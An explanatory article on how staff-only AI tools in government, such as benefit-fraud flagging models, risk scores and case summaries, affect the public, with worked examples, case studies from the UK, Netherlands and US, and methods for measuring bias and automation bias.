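# How AI Used Only by Government Staff Affects the Public, and How to Judge the Risk

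## Staff-only AI and the claim that it is safer

Government bodies use both public-facing and staff-facing artificial intelligence (AI) tools. A *public-facing tool* is one that members of the public use, or whose output reaches them with no member of staff in between, such as a chatbot on a city website. A *staff-facing tool* is one whose output only the organisation's own staff see. That output may be a list of tax returns worth auditing, a risk score next to a name, or a summary of a long case file. Many officials start with staff-facing tools because they consider them less risky. But these tools can still affect people who never use them, because staff consult them when deciding whether someone gets food aid, a licence or an audit.

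### One application, stage by stage

A hypothetical office decides 10,000 food-aid applications a month under rules like those of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-aid scheme. It has a hundred *caseworkers*, the staff who handle individual cases, and each decides about 100 applications a month, or five a working day. One applicant is a 52-year-old cleaner with a disability, high pharmacy bills and working hours that change every week.

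At intake she fills in a form, uploads payslips and answers a caseworker's questions by phone. Software transcribes the call, and a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) condenses the transcript and the documents into half a page of notes. So staff are already using a tool that summarises or drafts before anyone has made a decision on her case.

The office cannot examine every application closely, so it has to choose which ones to check. A flagging tool compares her form with wage records, finds a mismatch because she changed employers in the middle of the quarter, and attaches a *flag*, a mark that selects a case for extra checking or different handling. Her claim moves to a slower queue, and she has to find more paperwork. Large programmes depend heavily on this kind of selection. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Sidhu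 and Merluzzi, 2026) describes how the US agency for Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance schemes, uses roughly 250 AI models and about 500 staff to help review four to five million claims a day. That is at least 8,000 claims a day per staff member, so people can look at only a small fraction of them.

During fact-finding, when the caseworker phones the employer and reads the documents, a scoring tool can supply a number or a recommendation, such as the likelihood that an applicant has under-reported income or the amount of help a person needs. Arkansas used an algorithm to determine home-care benefits under Medicaid. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state over the algorithm, says it cut the eligible hours of thousands of people, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

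SNAP lets a household deduct medical costs from its income only if a member is elderly or disabled. A caseworker may want to look up a detail like this, and a question-answering tool answers from the policy manual in seconds. If the answer is wrong, the cleaner's monthly payment falls. It also falls if the answer is right but the caseworker's question left out her disability because the half-page of notes had left it out too.

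A drafting tool writes the decision letter, and the caseworker checks and signs it. If the caseworker changes nothing, the applicant receives the tool's wording. If she appeals, a second official reads the file, but its record of her phone call may be the same intake notes used for the first decision. A mistake at intake can therefore carry over into the appeal, the one stage that exists to correct mistakes.

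### How widely public servants use such tools

Sidhu and Merluzzi report 3,611 AI use cases across 56 US federal agencies in the 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 the year before. This rough count includes both staff-facing and public-facing systems, with uses ranging from facilities management to selecting tax returns for audit, so it measures activity rather than the effect on anyone's case.

StateChat, the US State Department's chatbot for its own staff, had over 62,000 users in June 2026 and was used at 98% of US diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026). Staff can use it for sensitive but unclassified information, according to Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026).

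Older surveys give some idea of the pace of adoption. The Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, cites one from October 2023 in which mayors reported AI use in only 2% of cities, and another from September 2024 in which more than half of senior-level government workers used AI applications regularly. The surveys asked different groups different questions, and the institute suggests that part of the gap may also reflect staff who began using tools for daily tasks without a formal decision by their employer. Someone assessing an office may therefore find that its official list of tools leaves out some that staff use.

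Heavier workloads will probably increase AI use. Medicaid and SNAP will introduce stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, and Axios reports that states are giving some of the time-consuming tasks to AI instead of staff. A small discrepancy, such as slightly different incomes on two aid applications, can cause eligible people to lose aid.

### Why officials regard staff-only use as safer

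In *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* (2025), the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA), which represents the agencies that run benefit programmes, says agencies look for "lower-risk, internal-facing use cases" that work on closed sets of data under "the close supervision of experts". In *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use*, Services Australia, the country's benefits agency, similarly assures the public that it experiments with AI "without access to customer facing systems" and that "All AI use is reviewed by humans."

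The best argument that staff-only AI is safer is that trained staff can catch its mistakes. The Roosevelt Institute recounts that when journalists asked New York City's public chatbot whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, it answered yes, although federal law forbids this. A labour inspector would have recognised the mistake at once, but a café owner might have acted on it. This reasoning is behind the instruction in the UK Government's *AI Playbook Posters* to "Make sure a trained and qualified person reviews outputs".

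Another reason is accountability. A named official signs the decision, a manager can question that official, and the applicant can appeal. There is also time to catch mistakes, because a wrong summary in a file harms nobody until someone acts on it, whereas a wrong answer on a public website reaches its reader immediately.

These are good reasons, but each depends on a condition that an office may not meet. Expertise helps if the caseworker has time to use it. In the invented office, a caseworker has about an hour and a half per application. If managers introduce the tool to raise output from five cases a day to eight, that drops to less than an hour, including the time needed to check the tool's output. A signature shows that someone accepted a decision, but is much weaker evidence that they examined it. There is no time to correct a flag before it affects the claimant, because the delay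 and extra paperwork begin as soon as the flag changes how the office handles the claim.

The word "internal" also covers both trials and use on real cases. Services Australia says in a later version of its page that its trials use no systems with live customer data, so those trials cannot change anyone's payment. The same tool would still be internal if a caseworker used it on real cases, where it could change payments.

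The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025) is a short form for low-risk uses such as summaries, drafts and policy look-up, provided a qualified expert reviews the result. Agencies may not use it for tools that handle personal data, make automated decisions or materially affect people's health, safety or welfare. Those tools need the department's full *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), which has three risk levels and assigns a tool to the highest one that applies. Expert review can lower the rating of some decision-support tools from moderate to low. Public-facing web applications and internal chatbots that advise staff on process both rate as moderate. Any tool that processes personal data rates as high, even if only staff use it.

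USDA, which funds SNAP, doesn't sharply separate staff-only automation from public-facing changes either. USDA (2025) requires states to notify it of "major changes", which include both substantially greater reliance on automation for work that state staff used to do and changes in how applicants deal with the agency.

APHSA asked 13 current or recent SNAP recipients, in three focus groups, about the idea of a chatbot for staff or customers. They generally thought it could help with very straightforward cases, doubted that it could manage complicated ones, and wanted skilled people involved throughout. Thirteen mostly urban recipients can't represent everyone on the programme, but they raised a difficulty that the argument for staff-only use overlooks. Recipients often cannot see how an agency works out their eligibility or payment, whereas someone who gets bad advice from a public chatbot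 can see it and show it to somebody else.

### Discretion, and where it went

All this depends on the caseworker, whose job involves more than looking up rules. The standard account is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). His "street-level bureaucrats" are public employees, such as teachers, police officers and welfare staff, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work. *Frontline discretion* is a caseworker's freedom to choose among lawful ways of handling a case. The cleaner's caseworker might accept a letter from her employer in place of a missing payslip, or ring her before closing the file. Lipsky's central argument is that street-level bureaucrats' choices, added up over thousands of cases, "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

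Legislators and senior officials still set benefit levels and categories of eligibility. Staff have discretion within those limits because welfare regulations are so long and change so often that staff can apply them only selectively. Many situations are also too complicated for a fixed script, and society wants officials to respond to particular circumstances. Staff also have too many cases, so they develop shortcuts to get through them.

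Lipsky recognised that staff could treat people unfairly. To integrate its housing racially, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule in 1968 that offered each applicant a place only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Some staff got round the rule by telling favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and by locating some files while others stayed lost. Such unfairness is one legitimate argument for giving staff a tool.

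In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) later described how computers changed such offices. They distinguished three types of organisation and traced the Dutch student-grants service through all of them.

| | Street-level office | Screen-level office | System-level office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Support staff | Lead the process | Decide |
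| Human involvement in single cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key people | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Dutch student grants | Until the mid-1960s | Gradual change from the mid-1960s, formal from 1986 | Gradual change from about 1996 |

Officials in the early service had great freedom and sometimes used it badly. A girl could get a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. The service began using computers in the mid-1960s, first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step forced it to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice officials "merely pressed a button",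 though they remained formally responsible.

That system of the early 1980s was a staff-facing tool by any modern definition. No student ever used it, and responsible officials signed off on the decisions. Yet it had taken most of the real choices away from those officials.

The choices passed to the software's designers, who had to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions. The designers of the student-grants system chose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading harms every applicant it applies to, whereas a caseworker's harms only that caseworker's applicants, but the designer's error is uniform and a single court ruling can expose it. Bovens and Zouridis also saw a benefit, since a computer can't notice that an applicant came by car and let that affect the decision.

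Their account fits software that applies written if-then rules, and much government automation still works that way. Around 95% of the automated workflows at Australia's benefits agency are rules-based, according to iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use*. The account is harder to apply to scores from a model trained on past cases, or to text from a language model. Nobody wrote down the rule behind these outputs, so there may be no designer who can explain the choice and no exact wording for a court to reject.

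### Automation bias

Even an official with full discretion has to notice that something is wrong. *Automation bias* is following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The idea comes from 1990s research on cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots and described how people rely on automated cues instead of staying alert and looking for information themselves. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA that extends the work to a nuclear-plant scenario, distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, they follow an automated instruction without checking it, or despite contrary readings from other instruments.

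A benefits caseworker makes an omission error if they never ask about disability because the notes do not mention it. Accepting a recommendation to refuse a claim, when payslips in the file show an income low enough to qualify, is a commission error. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can also erode people's control over present-day AI systems.

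A caseworker has minutes or hours to make a decision, while a pilot may have only seconds. But a caseworker's errors can be harder to notice. A pilot can see all the instruments, and the effects of a wrong action often appear quickly. A caseworker has to open the documents to find contrary evidence, and may never learn that a refusal was wrong unless the applicant appeals.

The number of households harmed depends heavily on how many of the tools' errors caseworkers catch. Suppose the invented office's tools produce an error serious enough to change the outcome in 3% of cases, or 300 applications a month. If caseworkers catch nine in ten of those errors, 30 households a month get a wrong decision. If they catch half, 150 do. The office could have the same tools, rules and staff seniority in both scenarios, and the system could be staff-only in both. Caseworkers without tools make mistakes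 too, so the fair comparison is with the decisions the same staff would have made unaided.

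## Tools that choose which cases staff examine

Benefit agencies, tax offices and visa offices all use software that flags cases for staff to examine. The software may apply a simple rule, such as the comparison with wage records in the invented food-aid office, or use a model trained on past cases. A flag takes effect before caseworkers look at the case, whereas they can, at least in principle, correct a bad summary or a wrong answer before they act on it.

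### What a flag triggers

The mildest effect is delay, as with the cleaner's claim. Some agencies also stop payments. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. DWP used to suspend some payments automatically but has stopped doing so. In the British magazine Big Issue, Michael Clarke of the charity Turn2us welcomed the change but worried about "the pressure on claimants to quickly engage with investigators." A claimant who misses a letter, or can't find an old bank statement in time, can lose money even though no official has decided she is ineligible.

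An official who goes through six months of bank statements will find more problems, including small honest mistakes, than one who glances at a form. So if two people make the same mistake and a tool flags only one of them, that person is more likely to lose money for it. An official who knows a computer has marked a case as risky may also read ambiguous evidence as suspicious.

Repeated checks can seriously harm claimants. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports the account of a woman whose claim DWP repeatedly reviewed, although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. A review is just as hard on the claimant whether a model, a rule or a person picked the claim.

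Someone assessing a flagging tool should start by listing everything that a flag triggers, including whether payment continues during the check, how long people wait (including the slowest tenth), which documents they must find, and whether the mark stays on their file after a reviewer clears them. Real cases are a better guide than the agency's description, because official wording can be narrow. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the rates were for groups that equality law protects. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), and gave no rates. Yet DWP has a model that sends some requests for advance payments to staff, who check them for fraud before paying. The reply may be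 accurate if a check before payment doesn't count as an investigation, but the applicant still has to wait for the check.

### How fair reviewers can produce an unfair result

Suppose the invented office's 10,000 monthly applicants are split evenly between two districts, Eastside and Westside. In each district, 4% of applications contain an error that would change the payment. The tool flags 500 applications from Eastside and 1,000 from Westside, and within each district it does no better than random selection. The reviewers are fair and find every error in the applications that reach them.

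| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Applications with an error | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged applications | 500 | 1,000 |
| Errors that reviewers find | 20 | 40 |
| Applicants with no error who go through a check | 480 | 960 |
| Errors that nobody finds | 180 | 160 |

Westside applicants face twice the scrutiny although they make no more mistakes. But the office's records show 40 errors in Westside and 20 in Eastside, so a manager relying on them will probably conclude that Westside is the bigger problem and the tool was right to focus there. Reviewers also found errors in 4% of flagged cases in both districts, so a flag seems equally reliable wherever the applicant lives. More careful reviewers wouldn't help, because the unfairness comes from how the tool selects cases for them.

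The next version of the tool may be worse. If the office trains it on the errors reviewers found and treats every unexamined application as correct, the data will show an error rate of 0.4% in Eastside and 0.8% in Westside. The new model will then rate Westside applicants as twice as risky as Eastside applicants.

Comparing flag rates between groups shows the disparity, here two to one, but doesn't explain it. Westside applicants might make more mistakes. To find out, the office has to check a random sample of the cases that the tool did not flag. If it reviews 500 unflagged applications from each district, it will find about 20 errors in each sample. That is 4%, the same rate as among the flagged cases, so the tool is no better than random selection at finding errors, and the districts have the same error rate.

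If errors instead turned up in only 1% of the sampled unflagged cases, flagged cases would be four times as likely to contain an error, and the tool would be useful. Eastside would have 65 errors in total (20 in flagged cases and 45 in unflagged ones), and Westside would have 80 (40 in each group). Westside would have 23% more errors but would still get 100% more checks. The records of the flagged cases are identical in both scenarios, so an assessor cannot tell from those records alone which one is true.

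The samples need to be fairly large. With 500 cases and a true error rate of 4%, the measured rate could by chance fall anywhere from about 2% to 6%. A sample of 100 would contain about four errors, too few to compare districts. Reviewers also shouldn't know which cases come from the random sample, because they might examine those less thoroughly.

### The Universal Credit models

New Universal Credit claimants who can't cover their bills before the first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. A model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent, and a DWP employee decides on those the model rates as high risk.

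According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, those employees receive no risk rating and don't know that the model sent them the case. DWP also mixes in other requests as a control group. This protects well against automation bias, since employees can't defer to a score they haven't seen. But it can't correct an unfair choice of cases, for the same reason that fair reviewers couldn't help Westside.

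DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It uses two ratios to compare each group with a comparison group. The first compares how likely the model was to flag their requests, and the second compares how likely staff were to refuse a request after a flag. DWP treats a refusal as a sign that the flag was correct.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative chance of a flag | Relative chance of refusal after a flag |
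|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for non-UK nationals closely resembles Westside's. The model flagged them more than twice as often as UK nationals, and staff refused flagged requests from the two groups at about the same rate. Multiplying the two ratios shows that non-UK nationals were about 2.2 times as likely as UK nationals to be flagged and then refused. This pattern would appear if fraudulent requests were more common among non-UK nationals, but also if they were not and the model simply flagged that group more often. The result was different for people aged 55 to 65. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but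 their flags were much less likely to lead to a refusal, so much of the extra scrutiny fell on people with legitimate requests.

DWP could investigate this further, because it already sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rates as low risk. Breaking down refusal rates in that sample by nationality and age would be equivalent to the unflagged check in Eastside and Westside. The published assessment uses the sample to measure the model's overall performance and gives no such breakdown.

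Assessors need to question even the headline performance figure. DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent requests than a random sample. It makes that sample by combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the ratio could hardly exceed 2, because staff would refuse the high-risk half at the same rate as the requests the model flags, and the whole sample's refusal rate would be at least half that rate. DWP may instead mean that it draws the same percentage of each kind, which would make the sample representative of all requests, or it may adjust the figures afterwards. In either case, 2.9 would be a comparison between the requests the model flags and the average request.

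DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, but acknowledged that the model was working less well than it had expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it to reduce disparities by age and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, which the charity Public Law Project obtained under freedom of information law, found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The IMA (2026), which monitors EU citizens' rights in the UK, has since discussed with DWP the 2025 assessment and what it means for those citizens. A model can produce a disparity by nationality even if nationality is not one of its inputs, because other claim details it uses can be more common among non-UK nationals.

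Age is the only legally protected characteristic in the 2025 assessment, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered DWP's optional equality questions for it to test the others, such as race and sex. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". An agency that wants to compare flag rates across groups has to collect data on those groups before it starts flagging.

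The advances model seems to have brought modest savings and done modest harm. Trendall reports that it directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. That is about 2,300 refusals a year, while DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. DWP credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which summarises DWP's letter to MPs, reports that DWP puts fraud and error on advances at between nothing and £60 million a year and cannot be more precise without a formal programme of random enquiries. When staff approved a flagged request, the person waited a median of one day for the money, while people whose requests weren't flagged got it the same day. A day's delay matters to someone who can't buy food, but it is far less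 harmful than a suspended payment.

DWP's much larger checking programme, Targeted Case Review, goes through claims already in payment. According to Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*, around 6,000 staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million, which works out at about £500 per review. The Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* reports that DWP uses automation and data matching to choose cases, and that it expected about 30% of reviewed claims to be incorrect. The actual figure in 2024–25 was 20%, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), so four in five of the claimants went through a review that found nothing wrong.

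A tool that chose better could reduce that number. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reports that DWP is testing an AI model to select claims for these reviews. DWP says that staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. Having staff decide doesn't address that risk, because a group can be at a disadvantage as soon as the model selects more of its members. The National Audit Office counted four other machine learning models in development or testing in 2025, and *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that DWP's own documents show disparities in pilot tools too. As a baseline for the new model, DWP would need to know how often reviewers find errors in claims chosen at random. The official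 overpayment rate of 9.7% for Universal Credit in 2024–25 can't be that baseline, because it is a share of the money, not of the claims.

### Two tools that staff could see

DWP hides the flag from the people who review advances. In two well-known failures, staff saw the flag and acted on it.

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit to parents in advance. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff, who could not see why an application had scored high. Staff stopped payments and demanded evidence, and the tax authority often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. The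 government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model was only one cause. Investigators also targeted all the parents who used particular childcare agencies, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. But combining unexplained warnings with those repayment rules was especially dangerous. A reviewer who gets a warning without a reason has nothing specific to check, so they will naturally search the whole file for something wrong, and under the Dutch rules almost any problem was enough to ruin a family.

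From 2015, the UK Home Office, which handles immigration, used a "streaming" tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Staff gave red applications more scrutiny and refused them more often. The independent inspector of borders warned in 2017 that the rating could in effect become the decision. Two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, took the Home Office to court, arguing that the tool discriminated by nationality and reinforced itself, since past refusals helped to make a nationality look risky. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court had ruled and without accepting the allegations.

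A high refusal rate among red cases is weak evidence that the colours were accurate, because the officials who decided the cases had seen the colours. The Home Office could have tested the rating by giving officials a random selection of applications without the colours and comparing their decisions.

### Rankings that change from one run to the next

Some offices rank people instead of flagging them, for example when supported housing has too few places. Child protection agencies similarly use scores to help decide which reports to investigate. A language model can produce a ranking without training on local cases, which makes it tempting for an office with a long waiting list.

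Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used two language models to rank homeless households in St. Louis for transitional housing, which is scarcer and more intensive than emergency shelter. They used real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. They gave each model the answers from two households at a time and asked which should get priority. A standard statistical method then turned thousands of these choices into one ranking. They ran the whole process twice with each model and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

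The agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, and four of the six results were 0.25 or lower. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, an agreement of 0.2 means that only about one in six households in the top tenth of one ranking would also be in the top tenth of the other, compared with one in ten by chance. A family's place in the queue would depend largely on which run the office used.

The rankings also had almost no relationship with the official vulnerability scores that St. Louis used. This is weaker evidence of a problem than the disagreement between two runs of the same model, because the scores themselves may be flawed. Critics say they are biased against some groups and oversimplify people's needs, and they didn't reliably predict who received intensive housing, except to some extent among single adults. When two runs of the same model disagree, no assumption about who deserves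 help can make both rankings right.

Both models in the ranking test were small and far weaker than those available in late 2026, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a current system. In a separate test on ten pairs of households, larger models including GPT-4 usually gave the same answer when the researchers repeated a question about a pair. The ranking test's method is still useful for any model, because an assessor who doesn't know the right answers can run a tool twice on the same cases and count how many people move on or off the list.

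### The case for targeting

Checking every case instead of using a flagging tool treats groups equally, but it is often worse for most people because it delays all the honest applicants. Before DWP had the model and other data-driven controls, every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance.

Random checks are also an inefficient way to find errors. At a 4% error rate, an office has to check 2,500 applications at random to find 100 errors. With a tool that flags cases containing errors at 2.9 times the average rate, it would need to check only about 860, sparing some 1,600 households a check. Finding errors can also help claimants. DWP argues that overpayments push people into debt when it later asks for the money back, so catching a mistake early can spare someone a large bill.

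Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases adds to this burden. In the invented office, reviewing 500 unflagged applications from each district would mean checking about 960 people whose applications were correct and who would otherwise not have been checked. The sample also has to be larger when errors are rarer. If only one application in 200 contained an error, 500 checks would find two or three errors, and the office would need thousands of checks to compare the districts.

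An office can make these checks much less burdensome by running them once or twice a year instead of every month, starting with records it already holds, and paying applicants on time while the check continues. Most of the burden then falls on staff. If managers say they can't spare the staff, the assessor should treat the tool's fairness as unknown, even if the results from the flagged cases look good.

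## Scores and recommendations: measuring how far they change decisions

A flag takes effect before a caseworker opens the file, while scores and recommendations reach the caseworker as they decide the case. A score estimates a likelihood, and a recommendation proposes an action, such as refusing a claim. Agencies often defend these tools by saying that staff make the final decision. How much protection that gives depends on the tool's *influence*, the difference between the decisions staff make with the tool and those they would have made without it.

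### Why the agreement rate misleads

The easiest figure for an agency to produce is the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the staff decision matches the tool's recommendation. Suppose the tool at the invented food-aid office recommends approval or refusal for each of the 10,000 monthly applications, and caseworkers' decisions match the recommendation in 88% of them. Many applications are straightforward, and a caseworker would often have reached the same decision alone, so the agreement rate doesn't show how many of those 8,800 decisions the tool changed. The other 1,200 are *overrides*, decisions that depart from the recommendation, and they don't prove that staff think for themselves.

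To find out how far the tool's recommendations change decisions, the office has to run the tool on some cases without showing caseworkers the recommendation. Caseworkers who can't see the recommendation might still match it 82% of the time, for example.

| Decisions per 10,000 cases | Staff can't see the recommendation | Staff see the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Match the recommendation | 8,200 | 8,800 |
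| Depart from it | 1,800 | 1,200 |

The tool changed at least 600 decisions, and possibly more, because 600 is a net figure. A recommendation to refuse might prompt some caseworkers to read the file more closely and find a reason to approve. If 200 decisions moved away from the recommendation, 800 must have moved towards it, and the tool changed 1,000 in total. The most it could have changed is 3,000. Because changes in opposite directions cancel out, a tool could change many decisions without changing the agreement rate.

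The 600 decisions are 6% of the caseload but a third of the 1,800 cases in which caseworkers would otherwise have disagreed with the tool. An assessor who wants to know how well caseworkers resist a recommendation should use the second figure, because in the other 8,200 cases staff would have agreed with the tool anyway.

Whether the tool helped or did harm depends on whether it was right in most of the 600 cases. Nobody can identify those cases, because each application received only one decision. But the office can have experienced reviewers, who don't know what the tool recommended, check a random sample of decisions from each group, and then compare the groups' error rates.

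### Ways to measure influence

A caseworker can't decide the same case afresh both with and without the recommendation, so every method compares groups of cases. Each method is prone to different errors.

| Design | What it compares | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | Cases in which chance determines whether staff see the output | The groups differ only by chance | Staff may apply what they learn from the tool to cases without it |
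| Staggered rollout | Offices that have the tool and offices still waiting for it | Includes the effect on an office's habits and routines | Offices may differ in other ways |
| Before and after | One office before and after it adopts the tool | Needs only existing records | Any other change at that time looks like an effect of the tool |
| Accidental outage | Cases during a fault and cases outside it | Staff didn't choose which cases lost the tool | Faults are often short and may affect unusual cases |
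| Cut-off | Cases just above and just below the point where the advice changes | Nearly identical cases receive different advice | Measures the effect only near that point |

An office that already has a tool can easily randomise access by hiding the recommendation in a random tenth of cases. With 1,000 hidden and 9,000 visible recommendations, the invented office could measure the six-point difference to within about 2.5 points, so the net change would probably be between 350 and 850 decisions per 10,000. Small effects need far more data. To reliably distinguish an agreement rate of 82% from one of 83%, the office would need more than 20,000 cases in each group.

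Randomising by case can make the recommendation's influence look smaller than it is. A caseworker who sees the recommendation for some applicants may notice that it often favours refusal when working hours vary, and start refusing similar applicants whose recommendation is hidden. This makes decisions in the two groups more alike. The office could randomise by caseworker instead, but caseworkers differ in strictness, so it would need many of them to get a clear answer.

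A staggered rollout avoids this problem but depends on the offices being comparable. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from 121 counties in eight US states to estimate the effect of adopting risk scores in child protection investigations. Adoption reduced the share of investigated children whom staff confirmed as maltreated by about 1%. A county that buys a scoring tool may also hire staff or rewrite its rules in the same year, and even a minor change of that kind could account for an effect this small.

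Comparisons that rely on outages need similar care. In Douglas County, Colorado, some child protection reports that arrived after 5 pm had no risk score, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). Evening reports probably come less often from schools and more often from police, so comparing scored with unscored cases would partly mean comparing school reports with police reports.

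### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

Most early research on automation bias involved pilots and medical staff. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for it in government decisions. Participants acted as members of a school board that had three new teachers and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that an algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that human consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

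The researchers made the scores conflict with the written evaluations. The teacher with the lowest score always had a good or mixed evaluation, and another teacher had the worst one, so participants had to decide which to believe. In the later experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had a common Moroccan surname for some participants, while the others saw only typical Dutch names. This tested for *selective adherence*, which is following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or existing belief.

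| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than human experts? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the first experiment, 11.5% of those who saw an algorithm's score dropped the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9% of those who saw the consultants' score. In both groups, about four in five dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation. With 605 participants, the share following the algorithm could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 18%, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

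In the second experiment, citizens were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname, and it made no significant difference whether the score came from an algorithm or from people. The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had recently broken, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the scandal may also have helped them recognise what the experiment was about, and a busy caseworker would not have the experiment as a reminder.

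Comparing an algorithm with human experts isolates the effect of the source. Comparing algorithmic advice with no advice couldn't have shown whether people were responding to a machine or to a number from someone who sounded authoritative. But because the design has no group without advice, it can't measure how much the advice changed decisions. The experiment would give the same result whether 2% or 12% of participants would have dropped the low-scoring teacher without any score. If 2% would have, a score from either source changed the decisions of about one participant in ten. If 12% would have, the scores changed almost nothing.

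The experimental setup also made evidence against the score unusually easy to find, because the written evaluation appeared in the same table. A benefits caseworker has to look for such evidence. The experiments are good evidence that people don't trust a number more just because it comes from an algorithm, but much weaker evidence that a caseworker will catch a mistake.

Training and background may matter too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than members of the general public. It suggests that training in decision-making, including training specific to AI, can reduce the risk. A short course for benefits staff may not have the same effect, since military cadets differ from the public in many ways other than training.

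### Early findings from courts and Allegheny County

Some of the first evidence from real decisions came from courts. In many parts of the United States, judges see a score estimating the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Kentucky made such assessments mandatory in 2011. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, summarised by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found that judges released more defendants at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges also tended to accept low scores for white defendants and override similar scores for Black ones. Experiments by Green and Chen found a similar pattern among members of the public, who followed a score more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

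Much of the later evidence comes from child protection. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to a US hotline, staff often have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or frighten a family with a needless investigation. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a tool that gives each report, or *referral*, a score from 1 to 20. Staff read the allegation and the family's records before they run the tool.

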